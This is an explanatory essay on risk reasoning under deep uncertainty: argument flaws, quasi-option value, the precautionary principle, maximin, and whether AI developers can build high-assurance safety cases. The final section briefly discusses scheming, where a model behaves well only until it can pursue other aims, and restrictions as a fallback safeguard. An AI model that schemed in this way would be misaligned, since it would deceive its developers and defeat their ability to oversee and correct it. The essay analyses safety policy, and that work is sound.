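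Doubt about an argument can lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, nearly any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that taking this doubt into account would not forbid every action. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but without any plausible mechanism, keeping hold of the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. Developers can't use this argument to dismiss the risks of advanced AI, because researchers have described ways in which it could cause a catastrophe.

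A second, independent argument greatly reduces the risk. If each argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. But arguments can share a flaw, just as safeguards can share a cause of failure. If a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, the total risk is about one in ten million, fifty times higher.

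The same calculation applies to the target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a yearly risk below one in ten million that a model kills 1,000 or more people. If the safety case has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, the yearly risk when the case is flawed must be below one in 10,000 to meet the target. The developer therefore needs a safeguard that still works when its main argument is wrong, such as a limit on what the model can reach.

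### When it pays to wait

A developer that cannot show an irreversible action is safe may still expect to know more later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that the possibility of learning more gives waiting an extra value, which they called quasi-option value. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible decision and an opportunity to learn.

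Suppose acting gains 10 units now. Later it gains 10 more with probability 0.8, or causes a loss of 60 with probability 0.2. If nobody can stop the activity once it begins, acting now is worth

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6

If people wait, they give up the first 10 units. But if they learn in the meantime which outcome to expect, they can go ahead only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 = 8

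Waiting is better by 2 units. If people could act now and stop before the loss, acting would be worth 10 + 8 = 18, far more than waiting. The gains and probabilities are the same in both cases, so the best choice depends only on whether people can stop.

An analyst who ignored the possibility of learning would choose to act rather than wait. The later stage loses 4 units on average, so without new information people who waited would never go ahead, and waiting would appear to be worth nothing. The 8 units this analysis leaves out are the quasi-option value.

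Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that this value does not always justify waiting. If the first gain were 13 units instead of 10, acting would be worth 9 even if nobody could stop later, and would be the better choice. They recommend including the chance to learn in the calculation from the start, instead of adding a separate bonus for caution.

The main objection is that people sometimes learn only by acting. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field contains oil. In the example, if waiting brings no information, waiting is worth nothing and acting is worth 6. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development, but ask whether getting the information requires development, and how much. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting the forest down, and Fisher and Hanemann think environmental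 decisions are more often of this kind.

If people can learn only by acting, a small trial may be best. Suppose a trial at a tenth of full size reveals the outcome, and its gains and losses are also a tenth as large. If the result is good, people expand to full size. The trial is then worth

1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.8

This is better than acting at full size and nearly as good as learning without risk. But some losses do not shrink with the trial. A small leak of a pathogen, for example, can start an epidemic just as a large one can. If a small trial still risks the full loss of 60, it is worth 1 + 8 − 12 = −3, and people should not run it.

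Much of the disagreement about advanced AI concerns which of these cases applies. Those who expect weaker models to reveal the dangers of stronger ones think developers can run small trials. Yudkowsky thinks the most important information comes only from a system that can already disempower people.

### The precautionary principle

Calculating option value requires probabilities, and nobody has reliable ones for an unidentified hazard. The precautionary principle is a rule for deciding without them. The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development states a weak version, which says governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Strong versions require governments to take precautions.

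*Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle to Deep Sea Minerals Mining*, a discussion paper for Pacific island governments, explains that the principle applies when an activity might cause unacceptable harm and people are uncertain about the harm's causes or size. The response can range from careful monitoring to a moratorium. The principle is unnecessary if the harm is reversible or acceptable, or if people understand the danger well enough for ordinary risk management. It was meant to move the burden of proof from those who want to protect health and the environment to those who want to develop. The paper also corrects a misstatement of the Rio Declaration. Some people were repeating that a lack of scientific data was no reason to postpone *development*, which is the opposite of what the declaration meant.

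The best-known criticism comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so anyone who tried to take precautions against all of them could neither act nor refrain from acting. Inaction can also be irreversible. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 people a year. If a regulator delays it for a year to look for side effects, those people die, and approving the drug later cannot reverse that. If there is a 1 per cent chance that an immediate release would kill 50,000 people, the expected loss from releasing it is 500 lives, half the loss from waiting.

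The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. For example, a country that saves energy instead of drilling offshore avoids a possible disaster without any appreciable new risk. The example is fair, although saving energy also has drawbacks, which have to be compared with those of drilling.

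Waiting usually does its damage steadily, and people can stop waiting when they learn more, as when a regulator ends a moratorium after two years. Extinction can't be reversed, so a limited delay is easier to justify than an irreversible action when the possible loss is very large. This doesn't justify an indefinite ban, because the losses from a ban also build up.

Sunstein accepts precaution against irreversible harm and proposes that regulators pay to keep their options open, as an investor might pay for the right to buy land later. The price could be too high, so regulators still have to compare costs. In climate policy, this approach favours cutting emissions early, which Sunstein calls "act, then learn". The equivalent for a risky technology is to hold back first and then learn.

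Another way to decide without probabilities is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends it for AI, disagreeing with commentators who think governments should not restrict AI over risks that nobody can quantify. Tokson points out that governments already act against climate change and pandemics without exact figures. He adds that people can roughly estimate AI's risks from related events, such as existing systems behaving in ways their developers did not intend.

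Maximin protects people from catastrophe, but it does not account for how likely one is. In the option-value example, the worst result of acting is a loss of 50 and the worst result of waiting is zero, so maximin favours waiting, even if the chance of the loss were one in a million and the expected value of acting were almost 20. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* accepts that people sometimes cannot assign any probabilities, and names AI as a possible case. But according to the abstract on The Living Library, avoiding the worst case can impose high costs or eliminate large benefits, even "miracles".

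Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that weak precaution is compatible with a weak innovation principle, because both require regulators to weigh the losses from wrongly blocking a technology as well as from wrongly allowing it. This is sensible, but it gives regulators no guidance when neither loss is known. The precautionary principle is most useful for deciding who must provide the evidence. If a harm could be permanent, regulators can reasonably ask the developer for a convincing safety argument before work begins, as the New Zealand court did when it required the salmon company to meet a threshold before relying on adaptive management.

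### Whether AI companies can make high-assurance cases

A high-assurance safety case would show that the risk of a catastrophe is very low, not merely that nobody has found a problem. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent over the period of a model's use as an example of an acceptable limit. Some sceptics used a standard of 0.25 per cent over a company's whole lifetime. They doubted that any company would meet it if, within four years, that company built an AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work.

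Security is one of the sceptics' reasons. A safety case provides little assurance about a stolen copy of the model, so the developer would have to protect the weights from the most capable governments. The sceptics think no company is likely to manage this in time without severely hampering its own work.

Another reason is that developers cannot rule out scheming, where a model behaves well only until it has a chance to pursue other aims. Suppose very favourable evidence reduced the probability of scheming to 3 per cent. If scheming would lead to catastrophe, the developer would still have to reduce the risk twelvefold to reach 0.25 per cent. Restrictions on the model might achieve that, but the developer would have to prove it, probably in a hurry, and may be unable to do so even if the model is safe.

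The sceptics also expect companies to go ahead without a high-assurance case, because waiting for one might take years and would leave a company far behind its competitors. They add that a careful company may do more good by staying at the front, where it could use its models to reduce the risks that less careful companies create. This argument has some force, but it is dangerous as a general policy because almost any company's leaders can believe theirs is the careful one.

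Sceptics therefore prefer direct risk assessment, including tests that could produce clear evidence of danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases harms developers' thinking, and that they should focus on collecting evidence.

Feakins and colleagues reply that this criticism does not apply to the safety cases they recommend, which developers build throughout a system's development. Aircraft engines are safe because of many design decisions made before testing, and tests such as firing birds into them are only part of the argument. For AI, those earlier decisions could include which training data to leave out, or whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

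This is a good answer to the complaint about thinking, but it does not make a high-assurance case feasible. Engineers can trace an engine's behaviour to its design much better than AI developers can trace a model's behaviour to its training. Starting earlier also helps less if there is little time left. Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows, and a year is far less time than the four years the sceptics assumed.

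The two sides also disagree about how to challenge a safety case. Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers consider a "risk case" against the system alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the people who first proposed risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have already rejected risk cases. That history is a reason for care, but it does not show that organised criticism fails. Ord and colleagues recommend something similar for any low-probability claim, with one team assessing the risk and another trying to show that the danger is real.

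Competition may lead a company to proceed without a high-assurance case. That is a reason for rules that bind every developer equally, but it is not evidence that the model is safe. OpenAI has argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing frontier training, though a documented argument may still fall far short of high assurance. The sceptics doubt that governments will impose strong enough rules in time. Without such rules, they expect that companies would probably continue even if company leaders estimated the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe at 5 per cent, and that some would stop if their leaders thought it was above 50 per cent.
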